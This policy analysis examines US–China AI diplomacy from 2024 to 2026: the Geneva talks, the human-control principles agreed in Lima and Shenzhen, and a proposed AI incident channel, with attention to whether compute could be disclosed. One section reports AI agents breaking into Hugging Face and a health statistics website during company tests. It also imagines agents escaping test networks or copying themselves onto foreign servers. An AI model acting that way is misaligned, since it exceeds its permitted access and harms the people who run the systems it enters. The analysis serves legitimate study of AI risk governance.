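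The phrases about sustainable development and safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the American readout from Geneva closely follow the March resolution, so Chhabra and Center were repeating language that China had already endorsed. The co-sponsorships show that each government could accept the other's general principles, and that neither thought it worthwhile to oppose a popular text. They also show that bad relations over chips did not prevent all diplomatic cooperation on AI.

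The two General Assembly resolutions on AI are only limited evidence of cooperation between the US and China. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors of the American resolution, so its support was hardly a concession to Washington. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military AI, and neither includes a request for governments to report their chips, data centres or training runs. The American resolution was adopted almost two months before the Geneva talks, so the talks can't have led to it. The Chinese one, on AI capacity in poorer countries, came afterwards, but it owed more to Beijing's existing policy at the UN than to seven hours of talks with the Americans.

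### A precedent, or an empty meeting

Those who valued the meeting did so mainly because it took place at all. The RSIS commentary concedes that both governments set low expectations, but argues that a first meeting in such a tense period was a good sign and gave later talks something to build on. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington told Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, that opening a channel was "ground enough" to call the day constructive, since the two countries would have to coordinate on AI for a long time. In the same article, Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University said that such talks let each side state its security concerns clearly, which makes misjudgements less likely.

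Singer writes that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes more generally in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances". Defenders of the talks can fairly reply that the White House had promised an exchange of views and delivered one. Faulting the meeting for lacking a joint statement makes little sense, since nobody had planned one.

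Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that week that the real test of the talks would be whether they continued. They did not continue over the next two years, so by her test they failed, at least for that period.

AI Safety in China credits Geneva with the statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima that November on human control of nuclear weapons, which gives defenders of the talks another argument. Geneva may have contributed, and the link could be a 2024 working group on nuclear command and control that Kimmel mentions. But the case is weak, because the State Department had been pressing China for such a pledge before Geneva, and the leaders might have reached it without a meeting on AI safety.

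The Asia Society paper's assessment seems the fairest. It says that when leaders endorse talks but no institution has the people and the authority to follow up, they get "a channel, not a process". In Geneva, each government learned what the other wanted to discuss, which was worth a day of talks. But the talks produced no working group with a date for its next meeting, so the 2026 negotiators had little to build on.

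### Whether anyone asked about compute

All the evidence that computing power came up in Geneva concerns China's access to it. China-US Focus reports, without giving a source, that the Chinese delegation tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfers and proposed joint research projects. American officials had publicly ruled out such projects the day before. China's complaint also went beyond buying chips. Xu and Yang describe Chinese unease about American plans to license cloud companies that rent advanced computing power to foreign customers.

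Singer mentions a possible bargain, "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. He says the idea was rejected in 2024, but not who proposed it or whether it came up in Geneva. Such a deal could in principle have led to disclosure, because a seller can demand to know where its chips end up. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the two sides reached that point.

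According to the Chinese readout, both delegations described what they were doing to make AI useful to the economy and society. This is the only part of the readout that suggests figures might have come up. An NDRC official could easily have mentioned the national computing programme, and perhaps its capacity target, though this is a guess. The target was already public in any case.

Three weeks later, Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the governments could, for example, exchange information on how each was aligning its most advanced AI systems with human values. He was among the Americans most eager to continue the talks, and his example concerned methods, as Bessent's would in 2026.

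The public record of the seven-hour private meeting consists of two short statements and some recollections, so someone may have asked about chip numbers without the question becoming public. But the American participants would have had good reason to mention it, because a Chinese refusal to discuss how many chips China had would have illustrated their complaint that Beijing wasn't serious. Washington may have preferred not to ask, since a question about China's computing power would have brought up the controls designed to limit it.

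The Geneva talks did not reach the first level of the scale that runs from shared definitions to inspection. Agreed definitions of an AI chip or a cluster would have reached level 1, but there is no sign that the officials discussed any, and they adopted no text. The closest item on the agenda was how the two countries define "risk" and "safety".

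## Human control of nuclear and military decisions: principles declared in 2024 and 2026

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific AI principle the two leaders endorsed while Biden was president. In November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on a similar rule for military decisions in general.

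Both are declaratory commitments, in which a government states a principle without agreeing to any way of checking that it keeps its word. Outsiders can check a commitment only if it concerns something they can observe. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, capped the strategic nuclear arms each side could deploy, so inspectors could help catch violations by counting the warheads on a missile. They would have nothing to count under a promise never to fight a nuclear war. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that such a war "must never be fought", according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*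 (2026).

Promises like these can still have some effect. Officials can cite them to oppose proposals within their own government, and rivals can embarrass a leader who openly breaks them. Both uses depend on people knowing exactly what the leaders promised.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes on 16 November 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). They signed no joint text, and each government published its own readout. According to the White House (2024), the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same phrase but says they "stressed" the need. Because the phrase is identical in both readouts, the two governments'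 officials had almost certainly negotiated it beforehand.

The surrounding sentences differ more. In the American version, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that military AI should develop "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout omits these points but keeps the parts about international cooperation and "AI for good for all", followed by the nuclear principle. Beijing has not publicly endorsed the omitted points, though their omission doesn't prove that Xi objected to them in the meeting.

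In the original Chinese, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, the nuclear principle is only the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, and the whole passage on AI comes near the end of the readout. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that the principle's place near the end may reflect China's reluctance. That seems a lot to infer, since a reader would expect to find the principle in the passage on AI.

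Neither English version of the nuclear sentence mentions AI. Headlines added the contrast between humans and AI, as in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. That reading is fair because the sentence is in a paragraph about AI. Sullivan also described the statement that way to reporters in Lima (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

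### How the wording came about

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing and executing a decision on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise for the United States in October 2022. In May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to say the same.

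That September, South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 countries endorsed its non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which closely followed the Western wording on nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had since changed its position, he said only that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and now they did. He left it to the Chinese to explain their decision.

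China had never made such a statement before, according to WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report from the American broadcaster NPR. GZERO Media wrote that the statement followed months of reported resistance.

China may have found the Lima text easier to accept because it covers less. The Western promise applies to actions that inform or carry out the decision, which would include the warnings and analysis that reach a leader. In Lima, the two presidents mentioned only the decision itself. Xi was also agreeing with just one other nuclear power, whereas in Seoul his government would have joined a document that many American allies supported. Beijing could therefore accept the Lima wording while still objecting to the Seoul document. This is an inference from the texts, and Beijing may instead have changed its position.

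### What the Lima principle leaves out

A decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a longer process. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and officers judge whether it is real. Advisers then present the options, a leader chooses one, and the order goes to the crews who launch the weapons. The Lima principle applies to the leader's choice and means, at a minimum, that no machine may decide on its own to start a nuclear strike.

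The principle does not cover early warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm; the satellites had misread sunlight reflecting off clouds. If software had done his job and passed the alarm on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have made the final decision, but within minutes and based on a mistake they had no time to discover.

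The same applies to targeting advice. An AI system could compare possible strikes and recommend one, and a leader with ten minutes to decide might just approve it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could start to depend on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He was speaking about military AI in general, but his point applies especially to nuclear weapons because there is so little time to decide.

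A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack can delegate launch authority by authorising generals in advance to retaliate. This is consistent with the Lima wording because a human would still make the decision, even though the leader would no longer control the weapons.

The Lima statement doesn't settle whether a leader could switch on a system during a crisis that then launches nuclear weapons by itself if it detects nuclear explosions, because neither readout defines "human control". Most people would call that an automated launch, but a government that wanted such a system could argue that a human made the decision by turning it on.

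### The reported understanding in Shenzhen

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions, which he called one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. His remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contain three different rules.

He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would cover even small decisions made in seconds. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor's approval, and neither country's navy has probably agreed to give them up.

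Bessent then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would not restrict such guns. Later in the interview, he said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. That might require a person only at the start and let everything afterwards be automatic. Being "involved" is also weaker than the control that Biden and Xi had endorsed in Lima. Neither side had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

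Bessent was well placed to know what the leaders had discussed. He was beside Trump at the start of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. He is also the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though the department he runs, the Treasury, does not command troops.

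Trump was vaguer, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to the Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). The newspaper asked the White House for more details about the agreement but received no answer before publication. The following week, VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

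China's account is more general. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He could have meant military systems, among others, but the account doesn't mention them. It presents this as Xi's proposal and doesn't say whether Trump accepted it.

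Xi had used similar language in Washington two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so his repeating it in Shenzhen is poor evidence of a new agreement. Bessent had also spoken of "keeping human judgement" in a speech the week before, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Both sides therefore came to the summit with some version of the idea. Trump and Xi may have agreed on it in broad terms, and Bessent may then have stated it more precisely on television. It is equally possible that they discussed military AI in detail and China chose not to publish that part.

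The leaders could have put the agreement in writing that same day, when they and Putin issued the declaration on nuclear war. All three governments published nearly identical versions of the declaration. Ozimek's list of its contents consists of nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, and AI is not on it. Putin's presence may explain the omission, since an understanding between Washington and Beijing had no obvious place in a three-way text, but it doesn't explain why neither of them had put the agreement into a statement of its own.

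| | Lima, 16 November 2024 | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Two readouts with the same key phrase | A US cabinet member's remarks in a television interview |
| Who attests to it | Both governments | Bessent; Trump mentioned only "joint guardrails" |
| China's account | Includes the nuclear principle | AI should stay under human control; nothing specific to military use |
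| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | All military decisions that AI makes, or only major actions |
| What humans must have | Control | Involvement |
| Agreed means of checking | None | None |

The Shenzhen rule would cover far more than the Lima principle, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's website includes the Lima principle, so an American official could quote that text if they thought China was breaking it. Beijing could deny that Xi ever agreed to the Shenzhen rule, and nothing published by late November would contradict that denial.

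### Can anyone verify human control?

Whether humans control a country's nuclear weapons depends on its procedures, training and software, most of which are secret. If Beijing showed American officers two people at a command post turning keys to launch a missile, the officers would learn that people can launch it, but not whether anything else can. To find that out, they would have to examine the whole communications network and the code that runs on it, then trust that nobody changed the code after they left. No nuclear power would allow such an inspection, because the same knowledge could help a rival disable its weapons.

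Governments could offer weaker evidence by publishing their rules for authorising a launch, letting foreign officers watch an exercise, or writing the principle into law. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the American military adopts AI, though Congress had not passed them when Frudd wrote. Beijing could learn from such a law what American officers are supposed to do. A Chinese law would probably reassure Washington less, since outsiders have fewer ways to check whether the Chinese military obeys it.

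The broader rule Bessent described would be even harder to check. A drone can look the same whether a person or its software approves each strike, and an operator may be able to switch between the two during a flight. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The plan is compatible with Bessent's rule as long as people order the major operations, but Beijing would struggle to tell whether they did.

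Spies or defectors might reveal an automated launch system, as they might a hidden data centre, but failing to find such a system would do little to show that none exists.

### Whether the principle prepares the way for compute disclosure

Sullivan argued in Lima that two nuclear powers have to start somewhere, so they should begin with basic principles and build from there. He thought the statement laid a foundation for working together on AI safety as well as nuclear risk.

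Moving from this principle to discussing compute would take a few more steps. The officials who agreed on one sentence about AI now know whom to call about the next. Each government has also publicly said that it shares a principle with its rival, which gives it a reason to ask how the rival is keeping it. Questions about AI systems would then be a routine part of following up, and after some years a question about computing power might no longer seem outrageous.

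That habit hasn't formed so far. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance that Trump would take the agreement further, and the official talks lapsed until 2026. The rule Bessent announced in 2026 was less well documented than the 2024 one.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably blame the interruption on the change of president. Trump's administration later announced its own principle of human involvement, so the idea evidently outlasted the people who negotiated it. But the public accounts of Lima and Shenzhen don't mention either government asking the other to show how it keeps humans in control.

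A chip count would not show whether people control a country's nuclear weapons. If China accurately declared that it had 500,000 AI chips, Washington would learn nothing about who, or what, can launch a Chinese missile. Software that interprets radar signals or passes on an order could run on a single server, so even a country with few chips could automate its nuclear forces, and one with millions might still leave launch decisions to people.

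Compute data could be useful without verifying this particular promise if the talks moved from nuclear weapons to military AI more generally, as Bessent's claim suggests they could. Some of the large models that armed forces use to plan operations may need big clusters, and a list of military clusters would show where that work could take place. But the governments would have to start with the sites they most want to hide, and the list would still not show which decisions the models were making.

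Another objection is that the Lima promise may have required no sacrifice. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and the agreement was to "maintain" human control, which implies that both countries already had it. If neither planned to automate a launch, their agreement is weak evidence about whether they would give up a secret.

China's months of resistance are the best evidence that the promise had some drawbacks for Beijing. It may have disliked endorsing an American idea, or its military may have wanted to keep its options open. The promise could also become harder to keep if faster missiles leave leaders with less time to decide. Still, it does not require a government to take the risk of telling its rival where its data centres are.

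When a reporter asked whether he was talking about arms control, Sullivan distinguished it from risk reduction. He said arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers ways to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He put the Lima statement under risk reduction. A national compute total or a list of sites would provide the kind of information he associated with arms control, namely how much a country has and where.

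Even on nuclear weapons, China's agreement to a decades-old principle has not brought it into talks on reducing arsenals. In Shenzhen, it joined the declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. Bessent reported "very robust discussion" of containing the growth of nuclear arsenals, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but the declaration doesn't mention negotiations to reduce them. The Korea Times reports that China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

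Washington also separates its AI principle from the question of chips. When Bessent announced the understanding in an interview, he said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States was cutting off China's remote access to advanced chips. According to Mint, his department had helped to write the new restrictions. He could promote both policies because the principle placed no requirements on either country's computing industry, which may be part of why Beijing could accept it too.

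## The 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China need regular meetings to ask each other how they are keeping to a principle such as human control. In 2026 they agreed to hold such meetings on AI and to open the incident channel. Both arrangements came out of the trade negotiations, and the officials in charge are Bessent and He Lifeng.

### The first session

When Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in Beijing in May, Washington presented it as a chance to spread American rules. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent told CNBC that he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". The two sides still wanted different things, since China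 had asked in Geneva for a framework led by the United Nations.

Just over four months passed before the dialogue began. On 7 September, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about press reports that talks would take place within weeks. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to the Xinhua report *Foreign Ministry: China and the US Are in Communication on AI* (Shao and Feng, 2026).

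The first session took place on 20 September, during a day of trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that the talks lasted about eight hours but does not say how much of that time went to AI. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined Bessent, and Li Chenggang, a senior Chinese trade negotiator, joined He, though none of the four works mainly on AI.

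Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security, and that Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Such transparency could in principle include chip counts, but the only proposal Bessent described was about incidents. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

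China's first account was much shorter. The Xinhua report in China Daily describes the trade talks in three paragraphs and ends with a single sentence saying that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry gave the session more weight, calling it the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese version, in Wallstreetcn's *Commerce Ministry: China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI*, also names He and Bessent as the leads. The dialogue was a first only for the trade teams, since US and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024.

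### The Washington agreement and its two names

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September. According to Berkowitz, the two countries would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, meet again by November, and open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Foreign Ministry announced the same plans, apart from the name. This was an improvement on Geneva, after which the two governments' readouts had shared hardly any content.

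Besides the AI channel, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to continue a Board of Trade, which had started operating that week. CBS News reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued these steps because working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The Geneva talks had not produced a working group.

The two governments disagree about what to call the dialogue. On 20 September, Bessent said, "it's going to be called the US-China AI dialogue". Five days later, the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points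 out. If Xi had agreed to change the term, his ministry would presumably have used the new one. He may just not have objected when Trump changed it.

The name could affect which incidents the channel covers. Superintelligence ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human, while AI also includes simple software such as programs that sort mail. A government could therefore avoid sending an embarrassing warning by saying that the model involved was not super intelligence. Washington seems unlikely to intend such a narrow scope, because the White House uses the new term for AI in general. But the two sides would have to settle the scope in writing, and they have not published a text that does so.

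| Date in 2026 | US account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 September, New York | Washington proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents | The trade teams also discussed AI; later, a "first dialogue" under the trade mechanism |
| 25–26 September, Washington | An "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for SI incidents, next meeting by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for AI-related incidents, next exchange in November |
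| 10 November, New York | The two sides will exchange testing practices and ways to keep humans in command, and set up the channel | The ambassador called for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture |
| 19–20 November, Shenzhen | The leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

### What happened in November

China's foreign ministry seems to have little part in the dialogue, although one of its officials led the Chinese delegation to the Geneva talks in 2024. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *When Will the China–US AI Dialogue Mechanism First Meet?*.

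Bessent gave the fullest description of the agenda on 10 November, at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Its agenda would include the exchanges on model testing and human command. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

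China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks With China at APEC* (2026) includes a summary of his speech, which covers peaceful coexistence and wider cooperation but not the AI dialogue. According to EconoTimes, China's published summary of the September agreement doesn't list model testing or human authority. The detailed agenda is therefore known only from American officials, and Beijing may not have agreed to all of it.

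Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The accounts of the 19 November meeting report the understanding on military decisions but no new decision about the dialogue or the channel.

Two days later, *China–US AI Dialogue Takes the Stage*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had formally confirmed a session for 27 November and that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda, participants and topics. The article does not quote an official or give a location, and as of 17 November neither government had announced a date.

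It is not publicly known whether the session took place. Searches of news coverage up to 4 December found no report that the two sides had met on the 27th, or that they had postponed or cancelled the meeting.

The trade teams usually publicise much smaller meetings. Their agriculture working group first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry posted a summary on its website, according to United Daily News' *Agriculture Working Group Under China–US Board of Trade Holds First Meeting*. The ministry also commented on the September AI session within four days. Its silence about the 27th makes a delay somewhat more likely than a normal meeting, though the two sides could have met and decided to say nothing until they had a result.

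### How an incident channel has to work

A phone line or secure mailbox is easy to set up, but it is harder to agree on what people at each end should do with it. The table lists the steps any such channel needs and what the two governments had made public about each by early December 2026.

| Step | What has to happen | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detection | A company or a victim notices what the model did and tells its government | Deadlines for internal controls at six US companies; nothing about how news of an incident reaches the channel |
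| 2. Decision to warn | An official compares the incident with an agreed threshold | General phrases only, such as "serious incidents" |
| 3. Sending | A known office sends the warning, at any hour, in a form the other side can authenticate | The line is direct and either government can use it; no office named |
| 4. Contents | The warning says what happened, where, and whether it is still going on | Nothing |
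| 5. Receipt | A duty officer confirms receipt and alerts the people who can protect the affected systems | Nothing |
| 6. Response | The receiver secures those systems, checks the warning against its own records and asks questions | Nothing |
| 7. Follow-up | The sender corrects its first account, and both sides agree that the incident is over | Nothing |

Detecting incidents depends mostly on companies, because they run the models. Six American firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House on overseeing their own systems. Mediafax's *White House Sets Deadlines for AI Companies That Signed the Accord* reports that they must announce by 31 December 2026 how they will introduce internal controls, which should stop models from unexpectedly getting into other digital systems. They must have minimum standards by 31 January 2027. These controls would help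 a company notice an incident, but the commitments that Mediafax lists don't include reporting it to the US government, which would need to know about an incident before it could warn Beijing.

The threshold for reporting an incident is the hardest thing to agree on. If criminals used a free Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Bessent would probably expect a warning, since he has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are reportedly using, according to United Daily News' *US and China Vie for AI Supremacy but Still Reach a Consensus*. Beijing could answer that it doesn't control how people use a model that anyone can download, and that it may know less about the attack than the hospital does. If the two sides reported every such case, the duty officers would soon stop reading the messages carefully, but warnings limited to disasters would often come too late.

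Christopher LaRoche criticised the plan on these grounds in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. According to EconoTimes' summary, he cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. He argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack.

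His criticism fits everything the governments have published. They could reply that they agreed on the channel only in September, and that officials can share a threshold without publishing it. Keeping it secret might be sensible, since hackers could learn from a published threshold how much damage they could do before the two governments talked. But the officials on duty need to know the rules, and the November session was the obvious time to write them.

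The experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) are more hopeful. They think the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses, such as poor cybersecurity, if each designates how it will communicate in a crisis. But they also see mistrust as an obstacle, made worse by accusations that China has stolen American AI.

### An example: an agent breaks into a Chinese health service

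The channel is most likely to be used after an accident during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The month before, during another internal test, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model reached patient records, EconoTimes reports.

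Suppose the website had belonged to a Chinese province. The staff there would see an unknown program on American servers trying one way in after another, much faster than a person could. They could not tell from their records whether an intelligence service had sent it or a company had lost control of a test. If relations were tense that week, officials in Beijing might assume it came from an intelligence service and retaliate.

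An American warning would have to give them enough information to find the intruder and to judge whether the explanation was true.

| Part of the warning | Invented example | What it reveals about compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The agents were active from 02:10 to 09:40 | Nothing |
| Systems entered | Two servers of a provincial health statistics service | Nothing |
| Cause | Agents in a company's test left the practice network; no government body ordered it | That the company was running a test |
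| Current status | The company has stopped the test and cut the agents' internet access | Nothing |
| Traces | The internet addresses the agents used, the accounts they created and the files they left | Possibly which data centre or cloud company hosted them |
| Harm | The company has found no copied patient records and is keeping its logs | Nothing |
| Scale | Up to 1,000 copies of the agent ran at once | A rough idea of how many chips the test used |
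| Contact | A named official who can answer technical questions | Nothing |

The number of copies is the closest this warning comes to disclosing computing power. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 50 copies of the agent at once. The 1,000 copies would then need 20 servers, or 160 chips. That is less than 0.04% of the 440,000 chips in SpaceX's filing for Colossus 2, so Beijing would learn almost nothing about the size of the company's clusters, let alone the country's. Washington could also leave the number out, since the Chinese staff would mainly need the addresses and the accounts.

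Warnings about other accidents would reveal a little more. If a model had copied itself onto Chinese servers, the people looking for it would want to know how much memory it needs and what kind of chips it can run on. If agents had escaped during training instead of a test, a frank warning would include the existence of the training run and whether the company had stopped it, so Beijing would learn of one training run after it had begun.

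The Chinese duty officer would confirm receipt of the warning and pass it to the statistics service, which could block the addresses and close the accounts. Its staff would then compare the American explanation with their own records. If the times and traces matched, the explanation would look more credible. A match still wouldn't prove that the break-in was an accident, because a spy agency that had been caught could write the same message. The warning would be much more convincing if it arrived before anyone in China had noticed the intrusion.

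This gives the sender a reason to hurry, at the risk of making mistakes. A company may need days to work out which of its agents did what, and a first report that was wrong would damage trust in the second. The sender may also have to explain how the agents got in. If the agents had found an unknown flaw in widely used software, American officials might prefer to keep it secret, but China couldn't repair its systems without knowing about it.

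Washington would also have to rely on Beijing to admit through the channel that a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American network, even when the admission might lead to new sanctions. Nothing public suggests that either side has promised not to punish the other for what it reports.

### Putting the trade teams in charge

Unlike the diplomats who ran the Geneva talks, Bessent and He already met regularly. Their September meeting was the eighth round of the trade consultations, and Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. AI officials could put questions for the other side on the agenda of the next meeting.

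Both men can also get things done in their own governments. He Lifeng is a vice premier, several ranks above the department head who led China's team in Geneva, and Bessent travels with Trump. Bessent's department also has its own reason to care about AI incidents. According to The Daily Signal, it had been working with the 11 largest US banks to fix weaknesses in their computer systems that powerful new models might find.

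The disadvantage is that the AI dialogue now depends on the state of the trade negotiations. The trade truce, under which Washington lowered tariffs and Beijing suspended extra export controls on rare earths, expires on 10 January 2027, according to United Daily News' *China–US Trade Talks in January Will Open a New Chapter*. Li (2026) reported in *Chinese Foreign Ministry Restates Its Position on Trade With the US* that in the week of the planned AI session, Greer's office was preparing new tariffs on Chinese goods. The tariffs were expected to stay within the terms of the truce, so they would not necessarily disrupt the AI talks. But Greer had taken part in the first session, and his Chinese counterparts could hardly treat the two subjects separately.

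The Treasury has also sanctioned some of the companies whose models the dialogue is about. On 1 December, the Chinese commerce ministry published a list of grievances that included American limits on renting computing power abroad and Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and their investors, which Washington had accused of stealing trade secrets. United Daily News' *US Government Warns of Investment Risks in the Mainland* quotes the ministry as saying such measures go against what the two leaders agreed. The same ministry had announced the first AI dialogue in September.

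Bessent doesn't control chip exports. In May he told CNBC that he knew nothing about approvals for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. In November he played down reports that he and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, disagreed about chip exports. If Beijing offered information about its computing power in return for better access to chips, Bessent would need Lutnick's department to approve the exports.

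The trade teams were probably a good choice to negotiate the channel but would be a poor choice to run it. An incident channel is most useful when the two countries are quarrelling, which is when they are most likely to break off trade talks. It also needs technical staff on duty at night who can recognize an agent's traces. Bessent and He could remain the political leads while a separate office on each side handled the warnings. Whether they plan to do this is not public.

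### Testing methods and the place of compute

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *China–US AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next* (2026) that a warning helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices partly addresses this. It would not oblige anyone to test, and Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

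Such an exchange could include, for example, a test for hacking ability. The testers build a practice network, tell the model to reach a particular server, and count how often it succeeds. To repeat the test, another country would need the design of the network, the instructions, the tools the model could use and the scoring rules. It would also need to know how much computation the model could use on each attempt, because a model that can try for longer often does better. The exchange would then include a figure for computing power, but only for a single test, and that figure would not reveal how many chips anyone owns.

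Sharing test methods is also easier than sharing results. Both countries could use the same methods and still test their own models in private. A government might still hold back its best tests, because they would reveal which dangers it worries about and developers could train their models to pass them.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, EconoTimes reports. He also warns that distrust could slow cooperation. Testing methods would fit his suggestion well. Rules for counting chips would also fit, because they would reveal no sensitive details, but a national chip total probably would not, since each government is likely to consider it sensitive.

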